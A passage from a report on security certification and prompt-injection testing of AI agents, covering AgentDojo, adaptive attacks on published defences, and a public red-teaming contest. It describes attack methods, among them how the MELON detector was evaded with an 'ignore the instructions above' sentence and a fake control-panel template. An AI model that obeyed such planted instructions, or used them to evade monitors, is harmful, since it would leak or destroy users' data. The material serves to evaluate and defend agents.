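| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 11 |
| Attackers the firewall resists | Enhanced-Basic | None of the rated levels | Basic |

The last two columns differ because an evaluator would have to decide what kind of equipment an AI model is. A model that anyone can use for a few dollars resembles standard equipment, so it adds nothing to the 4 points for the specialised tools. If only selected organisations can use the model without its safeguards, it fits the definition of bespoke equipment, whose distribution may be controlled or restricted. The firewall's rating would then depend partly on how well an AI company controls access to its model,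 and would fall again when a freely available model became equally capable.

A new Common Criteria evaluation can account for this, because the method already recognises that an attacker needs less expertise once others have created and distributed an easy tool. But an evaluator who scored the firewall before such a model existed would have awarded 17 points, and a buyer who reads the certificate later sees a rating based on that score.

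Ratings for smartcards may become outdated more slowly than ratings for AI agents, because many attacks on smartcards require someone to obtain the cards and take physical measurements. A model could help analyse the measurements, but the attacker would still need the card and the instruments. Attacking an AI agent through web pages or emails requires neither, and attackers can keep adapting their text to a particular defence.

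AI also helps defenders, and Anderson's model gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose AI multiplies both sides' testing by 100 and the vendor fixes every bug the defender finds. In a year, the attacker finds about 100 bugs. The defender finds about 63% of all the bugs in the product, so about 37 of the attacker's still work, compared with one before AI. If AI multiplies both sides' testing by 1,000, the defender finds nearly all the bugs, and the attacker probably has none left by the end of the year. More testing on both sides could therefore make a complex product much less safe before it makes it safer. The improvement also depends on customers installing the fixes.

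## What tests of injection attacks on AI agents have measured

Common Criteria rates an attack by the effort it takes, while researchers who test AI agents mostly count how often attacks work. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. Counting by attempt and counting by task can give very different rates for the same agent. If an attacker tries 25 times on each of four tasks and succeeds once on each, the rate is 4% of attempts but 100% of tasks.

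### How a test is built

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, is one of the most widely used tests. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account for messages at work, and a bank account. In each setting the agent has simulated tools, such as one that reads email. A single test has four steps:

1. The tester gives the agent a user task, such as moving a meeting.
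2. The tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read during the task.
3. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether it carried out the planted instruction.
4. Another program checks whether the agent completed the user's task.

The planted instruction does not have to look hostile. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note saying that, under a new company policy, anyone who moves a meeting must log the change by deleting a temporary file, number 13 on the cloud drive. The program in step 3 only has to check whether file 13 is still there.

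According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, agent benchmarks usually use a program to decide whether an attack succeeded. The program reads either the state of the simulated environment or the agent's tool calls. Some benchmarks add an AI judge for goals that a program cannot check. AI judges are less reliable because an attack can fool the judge as well as the agent, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

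Without step 4, an agent that refused to open any email would get a perfect security score. The step also measures how much a defence impairs the agent's ordinary work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, found that strengthening the agent's own instructions was the most effective single defence tested, but its effect on the agent's normal work varied between models.

The weakest part of most tests is the choice of planted text. Early benchmarks used a small set of handwritten attacks, and *AutoPI* reports that most published success rates still come from fixed sets. A developer can train a model on the published attacks or write a filter that recognises them, but a real attacker can write new ones.

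### Known attacks against new ones

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much the choice of attack matters. In January 2025, when CAISI published its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, the model was one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

Testers from the two institutes wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the workspace tasks. They then measured the attacks on tasks they had held back, so a high success rate could not come from tuning the text to particular tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

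CAISI also tested the effect of repeating attacks, using five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, and its successors are much harder to hijack, so the 81% figure does not describe current products. The increase from 11% still matters to anyone reading a security score, because only the attack had changed. A laboratory that tested only the published attacks would have reported a fairly robust agent.

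### Attacks designed against a particular defence

An adaptive attack is designed to beat the specific defence being tested. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks by the user, and others to stop planted instructions. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

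Each automated attack was a loop in which a program proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to propose better ones. In the search version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model was retrained on its scores. A third version used the target's internal calculations to choose words, but the researchers found it unreliable. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

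The search attack succeeded far more often than AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

| Defence against planted instructions | How it works | Success of the search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
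| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate filters that flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another filter of this kind | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

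MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from a planted instruction, so MELON flags it. The successful attack adapted to this check by adding a sentence that told any automated system summarising the text to ignore the instructions above. The agent then followed the planted instruction only in the first run, so MELON found no match.

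On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases and the human contestants in all of them. But a case counted as a human success if any contestant succeeded, so this compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people. It doesn't show that a typical person would succeed.

The study is a limited guide to real products. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the resources each attack needed, so their results cannot be converted into a Common Criteria effort rating. When it attacked filters, the attack program also received the filter's confidence score, which a company might not reveal. The researchers warn against ranking the defences by success rate, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks. All 12 defences depend on prompts, training, filters or hidden checks,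 and none restricts what the agent's tools can do. The high success rates therefore don't apply to an agent that has no tool for the harmful action.

Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail. They do consider filters useful, because filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

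Later work applies similar methods to more models. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that combines adaptive attacks with changing one variable at a time. This control lets a tester see whether a difference comes from the model, its tools or the wording of the attack. Comparisons between companies' published scores usually lack it.

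*INFUSE* covers more models. It tested 19 of them against 56 attack scenarios across 40 long tasks, for 41,824 attacked runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did, and agents rarely refused a planted instruction outright. More capable models were not necessarily safer. Filters built to catch harmful conversation did poorly at spotting planted instructions.

### A public competition

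Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection. It designed the contest with the British and American institutes and with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026) reports the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents with tools, such as email assistants and shopping bots.

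An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Most earlier tests had not required concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude attacks that hijacked the agent but left visible signs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition and the easiest to attack. Across all 13 models, capability was at best weakly related to resistance, and the company that made the model mattered more. Within one company's range, the more capable models sometimes resisted attacks better. For example, attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5.

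Gray Swan then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Its text described the agent as being in a simulation and included a fake control panel, so the planted instructions looked like system commands.

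The organisers gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and the two governments' institutes the full data, according to the accompanying paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Developers can train their next model on these attacks, which helps the model but makes the attacks a weaker test of it. Gray Swan planned to hold new rounds every quarter for this reason.

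The 0.5% is a share of deliberate attacks by motivated people, and most emails and web pages are not attacks. Dziemian therefore overstates the risk when he argues that even 0.5% is dangerous because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. He also observes, more worryingly, that participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended, so three weeks of attacks had not used up the weaknesses.

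### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model. In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down its injection results by the kind of system under attack, the number of attempts, and whether extra safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a restricted coding agent failed every time over 200 attempts, even without those safeguards. An agent that operated a graphical interface did much worse.

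| Attacks on the Opus 4.6 graphical-interface agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| By the 200th attempt, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| By the 200th attempt, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |

A buyer who saw only the coding result might have thought that Anthropic had solved the problem.

Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the June card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. The earlier Opus 4.6 had scored 0% on coding, but Anthropic may have used stronger attacks for the later figure, so the rise from 0% to 2.09% does not show that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6.

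An outside test showed the same trend. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Between those releases, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed to another advance in his post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The contents of Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the November card for Mythos 5.2 again has a separate section on injection.

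Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with nearly three indirect attacks in 100. Anyone who judged the model by its resistance to hostile users would have badly underestimated the risk from hostile documents. The two percentages alone do not show which channels carried the attacks, how many attempts each attacker had, or whether the attackers adapted.

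Google splits its safety reporting for the Gemini 3 models between a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, according to VentureBeat's comparison of four companies. VentureBeat found that the companies differed on each point it examined, which makes their figures hard to compare.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the outside security vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, a version of the newer Gemini 4. If this is right, the model resisted every other benchmark known to have been tried on it, a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was still vulnerable to the attacks in a new kind of test.

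Anthropic's figures are the most useful to a buyer because the company states the channel and the number of attempts, and for Fable 5 also that the attacks were adaptive. OpenAI's scores, though, make it easy to see the difference between hostile users and hostile documents. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own tests.

Tests support the conclusion that the best models in late 2026 are much harder to hijack than those of 2024 and 2025, even when attackers adapt. Attacks on coding agents succeed at a low rate, but an attacker may be able to try many times.

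### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

Someone who can send an agent one malicious email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, including 0.5% and 8.5%, the lowest and highest in Gray Swan's competition.

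| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% average success rate could mean that every planted text has a 1% chance of working on each try, or that one text in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case, but only a 1% chance in the second.

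The published results show that the formula tends to exaggerate what repeating a fixed set of attacks achieves. If all of CAISI's attacks had had the same 57% chance of success on every attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured average was 80%. That average could arise if four of the five malicious tasks eventually succeeded and the fifth never did. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that attackers would need only eight attempts to pass the 78.6% that Anthropic measured after 200. The Opus 4.6 agent resisted all 200 attempts in about a fifth of cases.

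It can also understate the danger, because it assumes that attackers don't learn from failure. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, and Nasr and colleagues used a loop that does this automatically. Defenders can adapt too, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages.

The outcomes of attacks on different victims may also be correlated. If thousands of agents run on the same model and read the same web page, a planted instruction that works on one will probably work on many others. Even if attacks rarely succeed on average, one that does could compromise many agents at once.

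Counting successful attacks has a similar problem. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack, slightly reworded. A team that reports 5,000 successes may therefore have found only a few weaknesses, and the developer would learn little about the rest by fixing those.

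Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some doubt about whether an agent is secure. Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He took this as a sign that the training AI companies now do makes injection much harder, but he still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

The arithmetic supports Willison's caution. Six thousand independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time if the true success rate were about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The test therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate that high, and at that rate another 2,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing a success. This upper limit applies only to attacks similar to the 6,000 that people tried. As Willison points out, someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

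### Testing is thickest where it is easiest

Patel describes a related coverage problem in certification laboratories. An evaluation is supposed to test every requirement in the protection profile, but laboratories test some requirements far more thoroughly than others because "test effort follows testability".

Patel's clearest example is a network device that must make secure connections both as a server, which answers requests, and as a client, which starts them. Testing the server is easy, because the evaluator starts the connection from a computer with the right tools and can change one setting at a time. To test the client, the evaluator has to make the device start the connection, and many devices have no convenient way to do this. Patel sometimes had to copy the testing tools onto the device. Both requirements get the same "pass", and the certificate does not show which the laboratory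 tested more thoroughly.

Some behaviour is hard to test because evaluators cannot trigger it from outside the device, such as its response when its random number generator fails. The vendor may then supply a modified version in which the evaluator can cause the failure, so the laboratory tests something slightly different from the product on sale. Evaluators also check the requirements one at a time, which leaves combinations mostly untested. Patel draws on work at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and does not say how common these gaps are. But the causes he describes, inconvenient interfaces and limited time, are not unique to that laboratory.

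Tests of AI agents have similar gaps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested Beam using Shade, an automated attacker it had trained on many attack strategies, including techniques from its public competitions. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of coding agents and personal assistants at work, then replayed each one on Beam from the point where a planted instruction would appear. An attack counted as successful if Beam carried out the attacker's goal.

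Gray Swan chose only injection points that any outsider could reasonably reach, which is a sensible threat model. But each one also had to hold text of any length, and the agent had to be able to achieve each goal in a single turn. These conditions make it easier to run an automated attacker, but they exclude short fields, such as the GitHub issue title apparently used in the attack on Cline. They also exclude slow attacks, such as a planted instruction that takes effect several steps later.

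The replays resemble Patel's modified devices because the model continues a recording that another model may have started. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that this can cause unexpected behaviour. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against Claude models, so Shade's attacks may work better against some models than others. The report therefore advises caution when comparing models' scores.

Among the channels through which attacks reach agents, web pages, emails, documents and ordinary tool outputs have the most tests. They are easy to simulate, since the tester only has to insert some text and run the agent once. Coding agents also get a lot of attention, partly because a program can easily check whether an agent ran a command or changed a file. Three other channels appear to have much thinner coverage:

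- **Tool descriptions.** A tester has to install a hostile tool beside various sets of trusted ones. AgentDojo's standard attacks arrive in the data that tools return, not in the descriptions.
- **Stored memory.** The test needs at least two sessions, one to plant the instruction and another to see whether the agent follows it. The agent may also shorten or reword the text when it saves it.
- **Messages from other agents.** The tester has to run a second agent, whose behaviour can change from one run to the next, and decide how much the agent under test should trust it.

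*AutoPI* counts memory and messages from other agents among the places where an attacker can plant text, so researchers do recognise these channels. Individual teams have also shown that attacks through all three can work. But a demonstration on one product, such as Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor, does not give buyers a success rate they could compare across models.

Combinations are even harder to cover. Most benchmarks plant one instruction in one place, but EchoLeak depended on several weaknesses at once. Seven channels make 21 possible pairs, even before a tester varies the tools, the permissions or the order in which the agent reads things. A laboratory can test only some of these combinations, and the easiest to set up are not necessarily the ones an attacker would use.

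## Products that change after they are certified

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. It can stop applying when the vendor releases a new version or the owner changes the settings.

The owner's changes are harder to notice. In Patel's examples, an administrator enables an old encryption method so an ageing computer can connect, or turns on a setting to trace a fault and never turns it off. Each change may be sensible, but it takes the device out of its evaluated configuration, and neither the device nor the public listing alerts anyone.

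Some owners never set up the evaluated configuration. Vendors often describe it in a separate Common Criteria supplement, and an administrator who works from the ordinary manual can run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists. Some devices also lose a setting at restart unless the administrator saves it. If the supplement omits that step, the setting reverts at the first restart and the device continues to run normally. Patel's main remedy is a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. Some vendors already supply tools that check this.

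### The patch dilemma

When a vendor releases a security patch for a certified product, the operator has to choose between installing it, which means leaving the certified version, and continuing to run software with a known flaw. Owners of the certified Cisco routers faced this choice in July 2026.

Installing a patch is usually safer than waiting, because once the patch is out, attackers can study it to find the hole it closes. But certification schemes still have a reason to examine patches, because they can reintroduce old bugs. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson reports a rule of thumb among software engineers that rewriting code brings back about 20% of the old bugs unless automated tests catch them.

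Some operators' rules require them to keep using the approved version. Anderson gives the example of the first real distributed denial-of-service attack, which flooded a target with traffic from many hijacked computers. The attackers used hospital PCs, which the approval process of the time had forced the hospitals to keep in an obsolete and therefore unsafe configuration. A rule meant to keep the PCs safe had made them easier to hijack, which harmed a target that had no say in the rule.

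Operators will probably face the dilemma more often. In a May 2026 draft of its *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms*, ENISA expects research assisted by AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos to increase the number of vulnerabilities that manufacturers must assess and patch.

### How a scheme keeps a certificate current

Anderson complained in 2008 that the Common Criteria standard left re-evaluation out of its scope. The countries that recognise each other's certificates deal with it in a separate document, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which sets minimum requirements for three procedures:

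- **Maintenance** extends a certificate to a product with minor changes.
- **Re-evaluation** sends a product with major changes back to the laboratory, which reuses any earlier results that still apply.
- **Re-assessment** checks whether an unchanged product still resists current attacks.

Patel objects that these procedures are too slow for vendors, who have to release patches as fast as attackers move. In the meantime, some owners have patched products without a valid certificate, and others have certified products with a known vulnerability.

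The European Union has tried to close this gap in its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a vendor that changes a certified product and wants to keep the certificate must describe the change in an impact analysis report. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major.

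*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. Its examples include a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability, so by default the most urgent patches need the slower procedure for major changes. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) give examples to help vendors and laboratories tell major changes from minor ones.

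To avoid the delay, a vendor can have its patching procedure certified along with the product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as the vendor claims, and that changes to parts outside the target of evaluation cannot weaken the parts inside it. The treatment of a later patch depends on what it changes.

| What the patch does | What the vendor may do | Effect on the certificate |
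|---|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the target of evaluation | Release it and report it within five working days | None |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Release it and send it to the laboratory within five working days | The certification body acts on a new version of the certificate |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product | The certification body starts its own work once the laboratory informs it |
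| Makes a major change to fix a newly found vulnerability without critical effects | Ask for an ordinary review | The certification body confirms, replaces or withdraws it |

The third route comes closest to resolving the dilemma. Owners run code that the laboratory is still examining, but the scheme permits this. The fourth does not resolve it for flaws that are serious enough to need a major change but are not critical. The advance procedure is also optional, so an owner has to check whether the vendor included it.

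### Monitoring and withdrawal

The EUCC also requires vendors to watch for reports of vulnerabilities after certification, both in their products and in the components those products depend on. They must analyse the impact of each vulnerability and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential. If a vulnerability affects other certified products built on the same component, the vendor must tell the holders of those certificates. This duty addresses the problem Estonia had with ROCA, when the warning named other products but not the chip in its identity cards.

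Under the EUCC, the certification body must withdraw a certificate if the vulnerability is exploitable under the certificate's assumptions and nobody can fix it. It can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year in total with the national authority's permission. A suspended certificate remains formally valid, but the vendor must stop promoting the product as certified and notify its customers. These rules give the EUCC a way to revoke what it grants, which Anderson had argued assurance schemes need.

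Each national authority must also check at least 4% of certificates a year. ENISA's public register, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, lists 112, so 4% of the whole register would be about five. The authorities choose the sample by risk, which should make it more useful than a random one. But their checks cover products and vendors, so they could still miss an owner who leaves a troubleshooting setting on.

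Re-assessment deals with effort ratings that AI attackers may have made outdated. The same laboratory re-examines the unchanged product, focusing on the vulnerability analysis. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. But the rules set no regular interval for re-assessment. A certificate can last five years, or longer with special approval, which is a long time given how quickly AI models have improved at breaking into networks.

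There is still little evidence of how well the EUCC handles patches in practice. According to *One year of EUCC*, by the certification company atsec, the EU's national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026. A talk at the ICCC conference that September, *2026 CC Statistics Report*, presented 2026 as the first opportunity to assess the EUCC's impact. ENISA's register gives no totals for maintenance or withdrawals. Most of the certificates it lists are for chips, smartcards and their software. These products are an easier test of the rules than an online service that changes every week.

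### What survives a change to an AI agent

An AI agent can change without anyone installing a new version. Suppose a laboratory tests a mail assistant and records three results:

1. Software outside the model blocks emails to outside addresses unless the user approves them.
2. Instructions planted in incoming emails hijack the assistant in 1% of attempts.
3. A hijacked assistant can read the user's mailbox, but no other private data.

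The first and third results concern ordinary software and permissions, while the second depends on how the model behaves. Four common changes affect these results differently.

| Change | Block on outside emails | 1% hijacking rate | Access limited to the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Still applies | Needs a new test | Still applies |
| The developer rewrites the system prompt | Still applies | Needs a new test | Still applies |
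| The user connects a company file store | Still applies | Probably applies to emails, but not to files | No longer true |
| A tool's description changes | Still applies to the email tool | Needs a new test | Still applies if permissions are unchanged |

Many companies access a model over the internet by its name, and the developer can replace the model behind that name. A replacement can greatly change the hijacking rate. In the results that Digital Applied summarised, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded about a fifth as often against Claude Fable 5 as against Claude Opus 4.8. Those models had different names, so customers knew which one they were using. If an unannounced update under the same name changed the hijacking rate as much, customers would be relying on a figure that was wrong by a factor of about five.

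That change was an improvement, but a customer can't assume every update will be one. In the research that Zorz reported, training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack.

A laboratory can partly automate the new test. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, it must see about 300 attempts fail in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Covering all seven channels through which text reaches agents would take about 2,100 attempts after each update, which a program could run overnight. Old attacks are a useful first check, but if they all fail, the laboratory still has to write new ones.

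The **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. Rewriting it doesn't change the model, so the model developer's tests remain evidence about the model. They are weaker evidence about the product, because the prompt's wording can be one of the product's main defences, as *INFUSE* found. A developer who shortens the prompt to make the assistant friendlier could remove that protection without changing any security setting.

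When a user connects a new data source, such as a file store, anyone who can add files to it gains a route to the model that the laboratory did not test. Old attacks can also do more damage. A planted email may work no more often than before, but the hijacked assistant can now also read the company's files. ShadowLeak depended on a connection of this kind, between ChatGPT and Gmail.

Anderson describes a similar limit in ordinary software. In his reliability model, test results give almost no information about how a program will perform in a different environment. The model concerns software bugs, so it doesn't prove anything about language models, but connecting a new source to an agent also changes its environment.

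A change to one tool's description can affect how the model uses its other tools. For example, an assistant may have an email tool that blocks messages to outside addresses. If another tool's description changes, tests of the email tool's code remain valid and the block still works. But private data may still leak, because the model can include it in a request to the altered tool, as Cursor did in Invariant Labs' experiment. Results from tests run without the altered tool apply again only if the user disconnects it.

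Microsoft's example of a finance team whose approved tool later acquired a malicious description was invented. Cline is a real case of software altered after people had come to rely on it, although the attacker changed the package rather than a description. The February 2026 release of Cline's command-line version, which came through the normal channel, included an extra AI agent that a review of the previous release would not have covered. ENISA's draft advisory lists update delivery systems among the targets that attract attackers, so the systems that deliver repairs also need protection.

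A remote tool can change while the installed software stays the same. Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool passed AI agents instructions that came from the company's servers, so a user who checked only the program on their own computer would not have found them.

### No fixed version to certify

Under the EUCC, a vendor must promise that every product it sells under a certificate is strictly identical to the certified one. A company that releases a new version every week could keep that promise only until its next release. If the evaluation took nine months, the company would have released about 39 newer versions before it received the certificate.

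The vendor of an online service runs the only copy and changes it continuously, so customers cannot set up or preserve the configuration that was evaluated. Patel describes two possible solutions. A scheme could certify the process that produces the versions and test a sample of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. He finds that neither is ready for schemes to use yet.

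Certifying the process would let a vendor release updates without waiting for a laboratory. The EUCC's patching procedure already does this on a small scale, though it still starts from a named version. But a company can follow a good process and still release a bad product. Anderson says that ISO 9001, a widely used standard for documenting a company's processes, can help a company trace and fix its mistakes but is very often a box-ticking exercise. He also says an expert team may depend on one or two people, so he would have the team lose its ranking when they leave. For an AI agent, the process would have to include testing with new attacks after each update, because otherwise the company could pass by rerunning a list of attacks that its model had learned to resist.

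Sampling gives direct evidence about some of the versions that customers use, and it works best for flaws that last. Suppose a laboratory tests a random 4% of weekly versions, a rate borrowed from the EUCC's minimum for checking certificates, and always finds a flaw if the version has one. A flaw present in only one version has a 4% chance of being found. One that remains for 26 weeks has a 65% chance (1 − 0.96²⁶ ≈ 0.65), but attackers might have half a year to use it first. The laboratory would also have to choose the versions without warning the vendor, who could otherwise take more care with the ones it expected to be tested.

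A stable core suits the parts of an agent that ordinary software controls. The core could include the code that checks permissions, blocks certain destinations and asks the user for approval. If that code is small and changes rarely, a laboratory can examine it thoroughly, and the laboratory's results should remain valid when the agent gets a new model. Patel advises vendors to design products so that patches touch the evaluated functions as little as possible, which would serve the same purpose.

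This is the most practical of the three for limiting what a hijacked agent can do, but the certificate doesn't cover the model, which is the part that attackers mislead. A buyer who assumed the certificate covered the whole agent would be making the same mistake as a bank that relied on the IBM 4758's certified casing to protect against flaws in the software inside.

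## Who sets the scope and pays the laboratory

A wrong threat model can last for years after someone points out the mistake, because the people who could correct it often don't bear the losses it causes. Drimer and colleagues list Diebold, NCR and four other manufacturers as the writers of the 1999 profile for cash dispensers, which omitted well-documented problems. If thieves exploited one of those problems, a bank or its customers would lose the money.

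### From the buyer's testers to the vendor's

The earliest American plan assigned testing to the side that would suffer from a failure. In 1970 Ware's task force asked the Defense Department to appoint a technical agent to certify its computers, either an existing body, such as the National Security Agency, or a new one run by a contractor. In a passage that Murdoch and colleagues quote, the testers act for the "Responsible Authority", the head of the department or agency responsible for operating the system properly. That authority also decides how long and how thorough the tests should be.

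The Orange Book evaluations followed this plan. Another American scheme, Independent Verification and Validation, gives testers an even stronger incentive to search thoroughly for bugs. The Department of Energy created it for nuclear weapons systems, and NASA later adopted it for crewed space flight. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the government hires a competitor of the company that built the system and pays it according to the number of bugs it finds.

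ITSEC, the European predecessor of Common Criteria, made vendors pay the laboratory instead, because European governments wanted to save public money and create a competitive market. Anderson calls this a "pernicious innovation" because a vendor could shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. Common Criteria kept the rule. The vendor also writes the security target, so it chooses both the laboratory and what the laboratory examines.

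Anderson's example is a national medical database in Iceland, which most of the country's doctors opposed on privacy grounds. Its promoters hired a British laboratory to write a protection profile. The laboratory restated their design in the language of Common Criteria and ignored flaws that had already been discussed on Icelandic television. Anderson and Fuloria (2009), in *Certification and Evaluation*, add that the security targets specified passwords and audit logs but avoided the harder problem of stopping people from combining permitted queries to learn about one patient.

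### An economic explanation

Anderson and Fuloria explain such failures with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 worth $2,000 and 50 worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so almost all the cars left are bad and the price falls towards $1,000. Vendors of security products also know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell.

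Certificates can solve this problem, but only if a careful vendor can get one for less money than a careless vendor. Suppose a certificate is worth $500,000 to any vendor and an evaluation costs $200,000. A strict laboratory would also require $600,000 of repairs from a careless vendor. The careful vendor gains $300,000 by applying, while the careless one would lose $300,000 and so doesn't apply. If a lenient laboratory passes both products without repairs, both vendors gain $300,000, and buyers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

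A lax certificate can attract less trustworthy applicants. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2006) studied seals that websites display to reassure visitors. In Edelman's data, as summarised in Moore's *Economics*, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal distributed spam or malicious software, compared with 2.5% of all sites. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A stricter scheme, BBBOnline, did seem to have some positive value, so entry requirements probably matter.

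When vendors choose the laboratory, competition among laboratories pushes requirements down. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to England's school-leaving exams, where schools choose among competing exam companies and prefer the exams they think are easiest. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards have complained of losing business as a result.

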